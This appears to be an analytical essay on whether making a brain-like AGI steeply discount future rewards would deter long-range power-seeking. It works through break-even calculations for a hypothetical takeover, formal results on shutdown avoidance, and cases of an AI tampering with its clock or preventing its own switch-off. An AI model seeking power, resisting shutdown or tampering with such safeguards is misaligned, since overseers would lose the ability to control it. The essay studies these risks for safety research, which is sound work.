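# Whether steep discounting in a brain-like AGI would curb long-range power-seeking

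## The proposal to make a brain-like AGI impatient

Time discounting means giving a reward less weight the longer one has to wait for it. People do it when they take a smaller sum today over a larger one next year. Engineers build it into reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. A few writers on AI safety have suggested using it as a precaution, by making an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do, too impatient to pursue plans that take months or years to produce a reward. Taking control away from humans looks like such a plan. An AGI would first have to gather money or computing power, avoid suspicion and perhaps behave well for a long while. It could instead put that effort into getting what it wants now, so an AGI that cares little about later rewards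 should not try to take control.

The intuition holds only if the plan requires giving something up now and brings benefits only after a delay, and either condition can fail. If starting a long plan requires giving up nothing, an agent that gives the eventual benefit any weight will start it, as one commenter objected when the idea came up on the forum LessWrong. Some kinds of influence also bring benefits immediately. So the question is how far impatience would restrain an AGI that learns, plans and wants things roughly as a human brain does.

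Power-seeking here means acquiring resources, influence or protection from shutdown because they help with many goals. The claim that agents with very different goals would tend to do this is called instrumental convergence. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Steven Byrnes, who writes on neuroscience and AI safety, traces this tendency to preferences about the state of the world in the future, especially the distant future ("say, weeks or months or longer"), because an agent with such preferences has time to benefit from investing in future options. Steep discounting is meant to weaken those preferences.

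Byrnes considers a more radical version of this idea, giving an AGI no preferences about the future at all. He thinks this would fail because the AGI would do nothing of note and a less careful company's AGI would outcompete it. Discounting is a compromise in which the AGI still has preferences about the future but gives less weight to more distant outcomes, and a milder form of his objection still applies. His example of something an AGI could do that today's language models cannot is to found a company and grow it over several years to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. An AGI that lost interest in anything more than a day away would struggle with that too. Designers would want a time horizon long enough for useful work but too short for a takeover to be worthwhile to the AGI, and it is not obvious that any horizon meets both conditions.

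### Byrnes's picture of the brain

A brain-like AGI is an AGI whose learning and motivation algorithms resemble those of the human brain. Nobody has built one. Byrnes describes the brain as using a form of model-based reinforcement learning that engineers have not yet invented. In this account, the brain learns a model of the world, imagines what various actions would lead to, and acts on the thoughts that look best.

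In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, which he last revised in January 2026, he divides this machinery in two. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain by volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It starts life with random settings, so that its first outputs are useless, and becomes competent through experience. The Steering Subsystem, essentially the hypothalamus and brainstem, holds what evolution wrote in advance: reflexes, instincts and the signals that tell the rest of the brain what counts as good or bad. Similar learning algorithms can therefore produce very different animals. A squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts in autumn, and a human's, in Byrnes's admittedly simplified example, rewards high social status. (That example is awkward for the impatience proposal, since the reward for status arrives with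 the status and not years afterwards.)

Reward influences action through what reinforcement-learning researchers call a critic, a component that learns to predict future reward. Suppose someone downstairs feels cold and thinks of a sweater in the upstairs bedroom. The sweater won't warm them for another half a minute, and the climb itself isn't pleasant. According to Byrnes, they keep climbing because a predictor in the brain, trained by past experience with sweaters, already rates the idea as good, and the brainstem provisionally treats that prediction as correct.

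Innate rewards differ from the goals that develop from them. Byrnes gives the example of wanting to get out of debt. The Steering Subsystem has no concept of debt, so the goal has to come from a long interaction between innate drives and what the person has learned about the world. Programmers of a brain-like AGI could write any reward function they liked into the source code, but the code would have no corresponding place for them to write the learned goals.

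Parts of this picture are disputed. Byrnes lists evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby among those who would probably reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Most versions of that dispute don't affect the argument about impatience, because it depends only on the weaker claim that rewards, predictions of reward and learned goals are distinct.

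### Two discount curves

The discount factor, written γ, is the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's value is multiplied for each time step of delay. A reward D steps away then has the weight γ^D. Because the value falls by the same proportion in every equal interval, economists call this exponential discounting. It gives a constant half-life of value, the delay after which a reward counts half as much as it would now:

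half-life = ln 2 / (−ln γ)

The shorter the half-life, the more impatient the agent. The half-life is about 69 days with γ = 0.99 per day and one day with γ = 0.5 per day.

Hyperbolic discounting weights a reward at delay D by 1/(1 + kD), where a larger k means more impatience. It describes many of the choices that people and animals make. The value drops steeply at first and then slowly, so it has no constant half-life. With k = 1 per day, the first halving takes one day, the second takes two more days, and the third takes another four. The table shows how a reward worth 100 now loses value as the delay grows.

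| Delay | Exponential, γ = 0.5 per day | Hyperbolic, k = 1 per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 1 day | 50 | 50 |
| 2 days | 25 | 33 |
| 10 days | 0.1 | 9 |
| 30 days | 0.0000001 | 3 |

Over one day these two agents are equally impatient. Over a month the exponential agent discounts the reward to almost nothing, while the hyperbolic agent still gives it 3% of its value, which a large enough prize could easily make up for. The payoff multiple, M, is how many times larger the delayed prize is than what the agent could have now, and the break-even delay is the longest delay at which the agent still prefers the larger prize. For M = 10, the break-even delay is about 3.3 days for the exponential agent and 9 days for the hyperbolic agent.

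Hyperbolic discounting also makes an agent change its mind. *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas*, a forum post that proposes extreme discounting for AI, gives the example of an agent that weights a reward at 1 now, 0.1 after one step and 0.09 after two. Offered 1 unit after one step or 5 units after two, the agent compares 0.1 with 0.45 and prefers to wait. One step later, the values are 1 and 0.5, so it takes the single unit. An exponential discounter never reverses itself, because each further step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. The post therefore recommends exponential discounting for machines.

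### Where the impatience would have to sit

"Make the AGI impatient" could mean changing the signal that trains the critic, the way the AGI scores the plans it imagines, or what it ultimately values. Proposals rarely specify which, although the choice matters a good deal.

The critic's training signal is the easiest to change. In the textbook method, temporal-difference learning, the critic's estimate of the present situation moves towards the next reward plus γ times its estimate of the situation after that. With a lower γ, the critic learns to predict only rewards that are coming soon. But γ governs learning from experience, and a brain-like AGI can also assign value to ideas. When someone climbs the stairs to fetch a sweater, the thought of the sweater is present throughout, so the brain can learn to value that thought in a single step from the eventual warmth, without passing credit back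 through every second of the climb. An AGI could come to value the thought of a large budget in the same way, and the discount would apply only once, even if months passed between the thought and the spending.

Impatience in how an agent scores plans acts more directly on a takeover, because the agent has to imagine a takeover before it can carry one out. The planner multiplies the value of each imagined outcome by a weight that falls with the outcome's distance in time. Such weights can arise without any real preference for the present. *Myopia and Discounting*, by Gabaix and Laibson, models perfectly patient agents who can only estimate future events through noisy, unbiased mental simulations. The noisier the simulation, the more a sensible agent shifts its estimate towards what it expected beforehand. If the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the event's distance in time, t,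 the average estimate shrinks by the factor 1/(1 + αt), which is the hyperbolic curve again. In the simplest case, α is the noise variance added per unit of time, divided by the variance of the agent's prior beliefs. This kind of impatience would offer little protection against a very capable AGI. Better forecasting means a smaller α, so the AGI would look more patient as its forecasts improved, even though its preferences hadn't changed.

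When economists and philosophers speak of pure time preference, they usually mean that an agent's ultimate values give less weight to a later good, even if it is certain to arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky opens *against discount rates* by distinguishing a discount rate in pure preferences from the apparent discounting that comes from inflation, other uses for the money or the chance of catastrophe. A commenter adds the example of preferring a dollar now to $1.10 in a year because the promise might not be kept. Discounting for risk is a poor safeguard. An AGI that discounted next year only because someone might switch it off before then would have a reason to make sure nobody could.

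The safety proposal therefore needs impatience in the scoring of plans or in ultimate values, and a short training horizon does not by itself supply either. In *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), Evan Hubinger and a co-author distinguish myopic training, in which only near-term results affect the reward, from myopic cognition, in which the system itself disregards the long term. They write that myopic training might produce myopic cognition but does not guarantee it. For example, a system rewarded for the coins it collects in each ten-minute session could learn to want coins within the session or coins in general. If both goals lead to the same behaviour for ten minutes, they earn the same reward, so the reward does not favour either.

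No one has a dependable way to write impatience into an AI's ultimate values. *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* lists this first among the scheme's risks, noting that the scheme fails unless programmers can impose a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) on the AI. This is especially hard with a brain-like AGI, because programmers write only the reward function and the AGI learns its mature goals.

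### How the proposal developed

The idea has circulated mainly in forum posts, some by self-described outsiders to the field. In an early LessWrong exchange about discount rates, one commenter wanted any AIs people build to have a "rather steep discount rate", arguing that market incentives have little influence on very patient agents. The exchange also includes the basic intuition in economic terms, that agents with high discount rates have little interest in investing.

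*Limiting an AGI's Context Temporally*, by the LessWrong user EulersApprentice, turned this idea into a design for prototypes. The post describes a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which could start a world takeover with a ten-minute phone call, though the results would take half a year to arrive. If the machine's half-life of value is short enough, the call is not worth losing ten minutes of ordinary paperclip production. The post roughly estimates that a delay of 100 half-lives would be enough to deter it. Developers could then gradually lengthen the half-life as their confidence in the system grew.

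*Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* supposes that an AI values a reward an hour away at 65% of a reward now, a half-life of about 1.6 hours. Converting the mass of the Earth would yield 6 × 10^27 paperclips, but if that takes a week, their discounted value now is 6 × 10^27 × 0.65^168, or about 0.00022 paperclips, far less than the value of ten paperclips now. The post proposes this discounting for testing, where a misaligned AI might reveal its misalignment for a small immediate gain, and not as a design for finished systems. It also says an AI this impatient might never become very intelligent, since improving one's own thinking brings no immediate reward either.

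*Can time preferences make AI safe?* is similar in spirit to these proposals but uses a different mechanism. It considers an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, whose utility drops permanently to zero at a set time. The oracle would gain nothing from a deception that benefited it only after that time, and the post suggests that it might even describe the scheme to its operators if doing so gained it some utility before then.

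This is a hard cut-off, not discounting. The agent values a reward equally at any time before the deadline and ignores any reward after it, however large. Under discounting, a distant reward always keeps some weight, so a large enough one would justify waiting. The cut-off looks safer in that respect, but only if the deadline falls before the scheme can produce its reward, and an agent with a month left is perfectly patient within that month. Either mechanism needs a trustworthy measure of time. The oracle post suggests dedicated hardware, perhaps based on radioactive decay, and *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* predicts that an AI would tamper with its clock by default.

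Readers of LessWrong tend to group all of this under myopia, and the site's *Myopia* page lists the post by EulersApprentice. But myopic AI is a wider category. Hubinger and his co-author use "time-limited myopic" for agents that care only about the present step (they write of a discount rate of zero, but in the usual notation the discount factor γ is zero), and treat these as one of several kinds of myopic agent. Even complete indifference to the future does not determine how an agent behaves. In their test case, pressing a button earns an agent 1 point in this episode and loses it 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press, but if it reasons that its predecessor thought exactly as it does, it may conclude that if it refrains, its predecessor did too, which would leave it 9 points better off than if both had pressed.

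Some work on myopia aims to do more than lower the stakes of a takeover. In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2021) bets that there is a simple kind of myopia under which agents could still do all the powerful things people want from an AGI but would never have a reason to deceive anyone. Such an agent might imitate a human expert's long-range advice without caring what came of it. One commenter pressed him on whether any objective can be myopic, safe and competitive at once, and that remains the hard part. Steep discounting is a more modest proposal. The agent keeps its long-range goals, and the hope is that it gives them too little weight to act on them.

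## How much impatience outweighs a large delayed prize

How impatient an AGI would have to be depends on how long a takeover takes to produce its benefits, and on how much larger those benefits are than what the AGI could have at once. For an exponential discounter the calculation is short. Suppose the agent can have 1 unit of value now or M units after a delay D, and its half-life of value is h. After D the weight is (1/2)^(D/h), so the delayed prize is worth M × (1/2)^(D/h) to the agent now. The agent is indifferent when this equals 1, which gives the break-even delay:

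D = h × log2(M)

Here log2(M) is the number of doublings from 1 to M. Each doubling of the prize makes the agent willing to wait one more half-life. It will wait about 10 half-lives for a prize 1,000 times as large as the alternative, about 20 for one a million times as large and about 30 for one a billion times as large. This slow growth is the main attraction of exponential discounting as a safeguard. Designers who underestimated the value of a takeover by a factor of 1,000 would underestimate the break-even delay by only about 10 half-lives.

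### A limit of 100 half-lives

EulersApprentice's rough limit of 100 half-lives comes from this kind of calculation. The post starts with the Earth's 6 × 10^27 grams of matter, at roughly one paperclip per gram, and adds a couple of orders of magnitude for the benefit of making paperclips undisturbed afterwards. The prize is then about 10^30 paperclips, which is close to 2^100, so if the alternative is one paperclip, the break-even delay is 100 half-lives. In the post's example, a machine with a half-life of one second would turn down any takeover that needed more than 100 seconds. A machine with a half-life under about 1.8 days would turn down the half-year takeover in the post's phone-call story.

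M is a ratio, so the estimate depends on the sacrifice as much as on the prize. The limit would fall to 80 half-lives if the machine gave up a million paperclips of ordinary production to make the phone call, and rise to 120 if it gave up a millionth of a paperclip.

The formula also assumes a prize of fixed size, but some plans become more valuable the longer the agent reinvests. If its resources double every 20 hours and its discount half-life is a day, the growth outpaces the discount, and the agent does best to keep accumulating for as long as that growth lasts. Exponential discounting restrains such plans only if the half-life is shorter than the doubling time.

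In the 35%-an-hour example from *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas*, M is 6 × 10^26 (the Earth's mass in paperclips, compared with ten paperclips now), or about 89 doublings. With a half-life of 1.6 hours, the break-even delay is about 143 hours, just under six days. The takeover in the example takes a week, only about a day longer. If it took five days, its discounted value would be about 210,000 paperclips, and the AI would wait.

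So the safeguard is only as reliable as the estimate of how quickly the AI could take over. The post proposes raising the discount rate if the AI might need less than a week. That may be hard in practice, because the half-life has to shrink in proportion to the delay. Deterring the same AI from a one-day takeover would require a half-life of about 16 minutes, and deterring it from a one-hour takeover would require one of about 40 seconds.

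### Leaving room for useful work

Designers also want the AGI to finish useful tasks, which limits how impatient they can make it. Suppose a task takes a month and its result is worth ten times as much to the AGI as whatever it could have immediately. By the same formula, the AGI will do the task only if its half-life is at least 30 days divided by log2(10), which is about 9 days. Deterring a takeover that takes half a year and is worth 2^100 times the immediate option requires a half-life below 1.8 days, so no half-life would deter that takeover and still let the AGI do the month-long task.

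In general there is a workable half-life only if

(task length) / log2(task's M) < (takeover length) / log2(takeover's M)

If the takeover in the example were worth only 1,000 times the alternative, any half-life under about 18 days would deter it, so the designers could choose one between 9 and 18 days. They could also reward the AGI every day for progress, so that it never has to wait a month for a reward. A very impatient system could then do long tasks, but only those whose progress someone can judge from day to day.

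The size of M for a takeover is the least certain number here. The figure of 2^100 applies to a machine that values every additional paperclip as much as the first. An AGI with more human-like wants might value controlling a planet far less.

### How impatient people and animals are

Human discounting is the natural reference point for a brain-like AGI. In a typical experiment, people choose between a sum of money today and a larger sum later, and the experimenter varies the larger sum to find where they switch. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, pooled such experiments in a meta-analysis and estimated a mean annual discount rate of 0.33, so that $133 in a year is worth $100 now. At that rate, a prize's present value halves with every ln 2 / ln 1.33, or about 2.4, years of delay. An exponential discounter with this half-life would wait up to 24 years for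 a prize worth 1,000 times the immediate alternative, and up to about 240 years for one worth 2^100 times the alternative.

The estimate of 0.33 is corrected for publication bias; the uncorrected mean is 0.80. Noisy experiments sometimes produce very high discount rates and sometimes produce zero or negative ones, but only the zero and negative rates look like mistakes. If researchers tend to leave those out, the published average comes out too high. The size of the correction is uncertain because fewer than two-thirds of the estimates came with enough information to compute a standard error directly. The correction makes little difference here, since even at 0.80 the half-life is 1.2 years and the limit for the largest prize is nearly 120 years.

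Individual estimates vary much more than that, sometimes by orders of magnitude. Matousek and colleagues found that people are less patient about health than about money, and that laboratory experiments and all-student samples produce higher discount rates. *The neural mechanisms of inter-temporal decision-making* (Peters and Büchel, 2011) reviews evidence that a person's discounting is stable even over periods of years, that addicts discount more steeply than other people, and that most pathological gamblers in one study were more impulsive in a gambling setting than outside it. But even an unusually impatient person discounts far less steeply than required. To turn down the half-year takeover worth 2^100, an AGI would need a half-life almost 500 times shorter than the human average.

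People also seem to give extra weight to immediate rewards. Economists often model this by multiplying the value of every delayed reward by a constant β, on top of ordinary exponential discounting. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies and estimated β at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. A β of 0.75 cuts the value of any delayed reward by 25%, so an agent with that β will not wait at all for a prize only 30% larger. It makes little difference when the prize is much larger. The break-even delay becomes h × log2(βM), which β = 0.75 shortens by only 0.4 of a half-life. At the average human rate, that reduces the 240 years by about one.

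Animals look far more impatient. In *Impulsive Choices Emerge When the Anterior Cingulate Cortex Fails to Encode Deliberative Strategies*, rats chose between a lever that gave an immediate reward and one that gave a delayed reward, at delays of up to 16 seconds. By the 8-second delay, they no longer preferred to wait. A hyperbolic curve with a discount rate (k) of about 0.081 per second fitted their choices, so a reward lost half its value in about the first 12 seconds.

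Neuroscientists can also measure discounting in single cells. Dopamine neurons' signals resemble a reward prediction error, which is the difference between the reward an animal gets or newly expects and what it expected before. In Byrnes's picture, signals of this kind train the critic. Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, trained mice to associate four odours with water that arrived after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or about 9.4 seconds. On average, the neurons responded more weakly to odours that signalled longer delays. Across 50 neurons, the average discount factor was 0.56 per second, a half-life of 1.2 seconds.

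The table converts these measurements to break-even delays, treating each as exponential discounting with the half-life shown and measuring delays in wall-clock time.

| Discounting measured in | Half-life | Limit for M = 1,000 | Limit for M = 2^100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse dopamine neurons | 1.2 seconds | 12 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Rats choosing between levers | 12 seconds | 2 minutes | 21 minutes |
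| People, published average | 1.2 years | 12 years | 120 years |
| People, corrected average | 2.4 years | 24 years | 240 years |

The rat and human rows measure different things, so they don't show that an AGI modelled on a rat would be safe and one modelled on a person would not. The rats sat through each delay repeatedly, in sessions where everything happened within seconds. The people mostly answered questions about money, often with delays of months, and Matousek and colleagues excluded estimates from delays of a few hours.

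The pace of the test also affects how impatient an animal appears. *Rationalizing Decision-Making* discusses experiments in which animals tolerated longer delays when rewards came further apart. We would expect this if an animal judges what it would lose by waiting from how often it has recently been rewarded. A half-life of 12 seconds is therefore specific to the experiment, not a fixed property of the rat's brain. An AGI with similar machinery could pass a fast-paced test of impatience and then be much more patient in a job where rewards were rare.

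### The slow tail of hyperbolic discounting

The table is generous to the safeguard because it assumes exponential discounting. According to Peters and Büchel, the hyperbolic curve usually fits people's choices better. Under hyperbolic discounting a prize of M after a delay D is worth M/(1 + kD) now. Setting this equal to 1 and solving for D gives

D = (M − 1) / k

The logarithm has gone. Doubling a large prize now roughly doubles the time the agent will wait for it, whereas an exponential discounter would wait only one more half-life. For two agents that both lose half their interest in a reward after one second, the break-even delays are:

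| M | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 second | 1 second |
| 10 | 3.3 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1,000 | 10 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 1 million | 20 seconds | 12 days |
| 2^100 | 100 seconds | 4 × 10^22 years |

The difference arises because a hyperbolic discounter's discount rate falls as the delay grows. If the reward is already 100 seconds away, another second of delay reduces its value by only about 1% for the hyperbolic discounter, but still by half for the exponential one. The same pattern holds at discount rates closer to those of humans. A hyperbolic discounter that values a reward a year away at 1/1.33 of its present worth has an average annual discount rate of 33% over one year, 16% over ten years and 3.6% over a century. It would wait up to 3,000 years for a prize worth 1,000 times the immediate alternative, while an exponential discounter with the same first-year rate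 would wait up to 24 years.

This makes human-style impatience a weak brake on exactly the plans that worry people, the ones with distant and enormous payoffs. Designers could try to compensate with a larger k. To deter a half-year takeover with M = 1,000, the first halving would have to come within about four and a half hours, which is at least conceivable, although the exponential agent needs only 18 days. With M = 2^100 the AGI would have to lose half its interest in a reward within about 10^−23 seconds. (A hyperbolic agent's preference reversals might also interrupt a long plan or give it a reason to change itself.)

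The largest of these numbers are too speculative to take literally, because they come from applying a formula to delays and prizes far outside the range any experiment has tested. The rats never waited longer than 16 seconds, but with their k of 0.081, the formula implies that they would wait 3.4 hours for a prize 1,000 times as large as the alternative. No one knows whether a rat would do that, or whether it could represent such an offer.

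Small changes in the shape of the curve can greatly change the break-even delay for a large prize. Peters and Büchel describe a variant with an extra exponent s, in which the value is 1/(1 + kD)^s, and report some evidence that two-parameter curves fit human choices better than one-parameter curves. If s is 2, 1 or 0.5, and k is set in each case so that a reward loses half its value in the first second, the reward keeps 14%, 20% or 28% of its value after four seconds. These curves might be hard to tell apart in a noisy experiment, but for M = 1,000 their break-even delays are 74 seconds, 17 minutes and 3.9 days.

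A designer who measures an AGI's impatience over short delays and small rewards learns little about how it would weigh a takeover. Testing it over delays as long as the plans that worry the designer would be safer but slow, and no tester can offer a reward comparable to control of a planet.

### Many timescales at once

A brain may not have one discount rate at all. Suppose an agent values the future with several exponential discounters at once and adds up their verdicts. Discounter i has a half-life h_i and a weight w_i, and the weights sum to 1. The total weight of a reward after a delay D is then

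w_1 × (1/2)^(D/h_1) + w_2 × (1/2)^(D/h_2) + …

Every term is positive, so the total is never smaller than the term for the slowest discounter. If that discounter alone would value the prize at 1 or more, the whole agent will wait. The break-even delay is therefore at least

h_slow × log2(w_slow × M)

whenever w_slow × M is greater than 1.

Suppose 99% of the weight goes to a half-life of one second and 1% to a half-life of one day. In a test lasting a few seconds, this agent would appear to have a half-life of about one second, and for M = 1,000 a tester would predict a limit of ten seconds. The slow discounter's 1% raises the limit to at least 3.3 days. Reducing that weight does not lower the limit much, because the limit depends on the weight's logarithm. Against a prize of 2^100, cutting the slow discounter's weight from 100% to 1% takes fewer than seven half-lives off a limit of 100.

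The brain seems to contain a mixture of this kind. Masset and colleagues found that neurons' discount factors varied widely around an average of 0.56, with a standard deviation of 0.21. A neuron one standard deviation above the average has a half-life more than twice as long as the average neuron's. They also recorded 43 neurons in a second task, a virtual-reality track with a reward at the end. Neurons that discounted slowly in one task tended to do so in the other, though the correlation was moderate (0.45). That suggests the spread is partly a lasting property of the cells.

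A companion study in *Nature* by Margarida Sousa and colleagues also found that some dopamine neurons favour immediate rewards and others are more sensitive to delayed ones, according to Neuroscience News' *Dopamine Neurons Map Future Rewards, Not Just Past Ones*. When rewards were usually delayed, the neurons became more sensitive to distant rewards. If an AGI's discounters adapted in this way, the slowest half-life would change too.

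In rats, the timescales differ between parts of the striatum, a region that receives dopamine and helps to select actions. Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, measured dopamine release after tones that announced a reward in 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. Discounting was fastest in the dorsolateral part, which deals with brief movements, and slowest in the ventral part. They reproduced their main findings in a neural network with three sub-networks, whose discounting corresponds to half-lives of about 1.4 seconds, 7 seconds and 12 minutes. These half-lives are model settings rather than measurements, but they make a good example. An agent that weighted all three equally in a choice would wait at least 97 minutes for a prize with M = 1,000. With only the two faster ones, it would wait about a minute.

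A mixture of exponential discounters could also produce a hyperbolic curve. In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (2009), Kurth-Nelson and Redish built a model agent out of many small agents, each with its own exponential discount factor, and the agent as a whole discounted hyperbolically. If the discounters' rates (ln 2 divided by the half-life) follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average of their discount curves at delay D is exactly 1/(1 + kD). Masset and colleagues' recordings fit this account, since the exponential curve described single neurons better than the hyperbolic one did.

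It also gives a reason to distrust the hyperbola at extreme delays. The exact result requires some discounters with rates arbitrarily close to zero. A real brain has a finite number of neurons, so one of them has the lowest discount rate. At long enough delays, only that neuron's contribution remains, and value falls exponentially. The limit of 4 × 10^22 years would therefore not apply. The true limit would depend on the longest half-life, which an experiment with short delays would probably miss.

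The lower bound above depends on how the brain combines its predictions over different timescales, which is still unknown (Mohebi and colleagues leave the question open). The bound would hold if the brain added the predictions up, but not if the fast discounters could override the slow ones. The neurons' discount factors also don't translate directly into behaviour. Masset and colleagues measured behavioural discounting by how mice licked before a reward, and found no correlation with the discounting of the mice's neurons. And all the half-lives measured in these cells are far too short to explain how people save for a pension, so long-range human planning presumably relies on something more, such as the value people learn to attach to the thought of a distant outcome.

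A mixture could also be worse than its slowest member. A single discounter can't distinguish a small reward soon from a large one later, because both can have the same value. With several discounters, the pattern of values reveals how large the reward is and when it will come. In simulations by Masset and colleagues, a network that received values from several exponential discounters learned to estimate a reward's value under hyperbolic discounting, which a network that received values from only one could not do reliably. An AGI with several discounters in its critic could in principle recover a reward's size and timing, then apply whatever discount its planner used, including a much milder one.

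A designer would have to shorten the longest discounting timescale as well as lower the average discount factor. That long timescale probably serves a purpose. Mohebi and colleagues cite a large literature in which the ventral striatum helps animals avoid impulsive choices and work for delayed rewards. An AGI without a slow discounter might be safer but much less useful.

### When more of the prize stops helping

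So far M has been free to grow with the size of the prize. It grows much less if the agent's utility levels off, meaning that each additional unit is worth less than the one before. Economists generally assume something like this about people. Kalenscher and Pennartz (2008), in *Is a bird in the hand worth two in the future?*, describe utility functions for gains as concave, rising ever more slowly as a person's assets increase. (This also complicates the measurements above. If $133 is less than 33% better than $100, someone who demands $133 to wait a year is less impatient than the 33% suggests.)

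Under square-root utility, for instance, a prize with a million times as many paperclips is only 1,000 times as good. This cuts the longest delay an exponential discounter would accept from 20 half-lives to 10, and the longest a hyperbolic discounter would accept from about a million times the first half-life to about 1,000 times. That helps, but the prize can still grow without bound.

A ceiling on utility is more effective. *Two Stupid AI Alignment Ideas* combines the 35% discount with a reward of 1 for the first paperclip, 0.5 for the second, 0.25 for the third and so on, so the total can never exceed 2. Ten paperclips now are worth 1.998. A guaranteed ability to turn the entire universe into paperclips one minute later is worth 2 × 0.65^(1/60), or 1.986, so the AI takes the ten paperclips. M is only about 1.001, so the break-even delay is roughly eight seconds.

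With M this small, the shape of the discount curve hardly matters. At M = 2, an exponential and a hyperbolic discounter with the same first half-life have the same break-even delay, and below 2 the hyperbolic one is slightly less willing to wait. A ceiling on utility therefore removes most of the danger of the slow tail. It also limits the value of small chances at enormous prizes, which logarithmic utility can't do. As a LessWrong commenter pointed out, an AI with unlimited utility might pursue a 0.0001% chance of creating a universe with so many paperclips that even the logarithm of their number is astronomically large. If utility has a ceiling, that chance is worth at most a millionth of the ceiling.

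The ceiling has to apply to the whole future, though. Suppose it reset every hour, so that the paperclip AI could earn up to 2 units each hour. Under exponential discounting at 35% an hour, an endless series of perfect hours is worth 2/(1 − 0.65), or about 5.7, so permanent control is worth less than three times the ten paperclips. Under hyperbolic discounting the same series has no finite value, because the sum of 1/(1 + kD) over all future hours grows without limit. A hyperbolic discounter with an hourly ceiling could again find permanent control worth almost any wait.

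The protection also depends on how close the AGI can get to its maximum without taking over. An AI that could make only one paperclip now would have M = 2 and would wait up to 1.6 hours for the universe. One that could get only a twentieth of its maximum would have M = 20 and a limit of 4.3 half-lives, still far below 100. In the earlier example of a month-long task and a half-year takeover, M = 20 for the takeover would allow any half-life between about 9 and 42 days, whereas no half-life worked for the paperclip maximiser.

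A ceiling on utility also weakens motivation. After ten paperclips, the AI in the example has less than a thousandth of its possible utility left to gain, so it has almost no reason to make an eleventh. Designers would have to set the ceiling high enough for the work they wanted done, and in a brain-like AGI they could do so only through innate rewards.

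## What formal models say about discounting and power-seeking

Calculating a break-even delay requires knowing what the AGI wants and how much of it a takeover would bring, and designers may know neither. In a small body of formal work, researchers try to avoid needing this knowledge by identifying positions that would help an agent whatever its goals. Several of their models include a discount factor, so we can see what happens to the conclusions when the agent is impatient.

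### POWER and the planning horizon

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They work with Markov decision processes, simplified worlds in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. For a given reward function, V*(s, γ) is the largest discounted total the agent could collect starting from state s. Averaging over many possible reward functions gives a quantity they call POWER:

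POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The definition of POWER subtracts R(s), the reward in the starting state, because the agent cannot control where it starts. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the discounted total into a weighted average reward per step, so POWER stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose rewards are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If γ is close to 0, only the next state's reward matters, so the POWER of a state with n exits is the average value of the best of n random rewards, which is n/(n + 1). A state with one exit has a POWER of 0.5 and a state with three exits has 0.75, wherever the exits lead. If γ is close to 1, rewards along the way matter little, and POWER depends on how good a place the agent can eventually settle in.

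From one position, an agent can step straight into any of three places and stay there. From a second, it must walk down a corridor for n steps before it can settle in any of 99 places. The first position has a POWER of 0.75 at every discount factor γ, and the second has 0.5 + 0.49γ^n. With a ten-step corridor, the second has more POWER only if the agent's half-life is longer than about ten steps.

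Increasing the number of places at the end from 99 to a million would lower the threshold only from 10.3 steps to 10.0, because no reward here can exceed 1 and the average reward is already 0.5. Because of this cap, this version of POWER understates the pull of distant options on an agent whose best outcome is vastly better than its average one.

Experiments on small grids show the same shift. In one maze, an agent with γ = 0.01 had about the same POWER at every junction, less in the corridors and least at dead ends. With γ = 0.99, POWER was highest in a few central cells from which the agent could reach the whole maze quickly. The experimenters suggested that far-sighted agents might therefore compete for the same few positions, although they tested only one agent at a time.

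### How far the theorems reach

An agent with a particular reward function may have no use for the position with the most POWER, so Turner and colleagues also ask which moves are optimal for most reward functions. They define "most" by taking a reward function and considering every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. If one move opens up a copy of all the options that another move does, and possibly more, then at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the first move as favour the second.

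That result covers every value of γ, so it applies to very impatient agents too. But it requires a close match between the two sets of options, a condition they acknowledge is hard to satisfy. It also allows a tie, which occurs in their main example when γ is 0 and the rewards are independent and identically distributed. The agent is as likely to enter a room with more long-run options as one with fewer, because each offers a single next state.

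Their result about avoiding shutdown applies only to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, the case γ = 1. They illustrate it with Pac-Man, in which being caught by a ghost leads to a permanent "game over" state. Suppose the player can end the game or move into either of two safe cells, and every state, including "game over", has an independent random reward. With γ = 0, ending the game is best for one reward function in three. With γ = 1 and 1,000 other states to settle in, it is best for at most about one in a thousand. By this measure, steep discounting greatly weakens the tendency to stay in the game.

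Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when γ is close to 1. They offer no corresponding conjecture for agents that discount steeply. Resource accumulation is closer to what worries people than the behavior their theorems cover.

All these results concern agents that choose perfectly, which no brain does. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends the theory to many other decision-making procedures. He also finds that as the power at stake grows, a larger share of a procedure's possible settings leads to power-seeking.

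### An AI that humans can shut down

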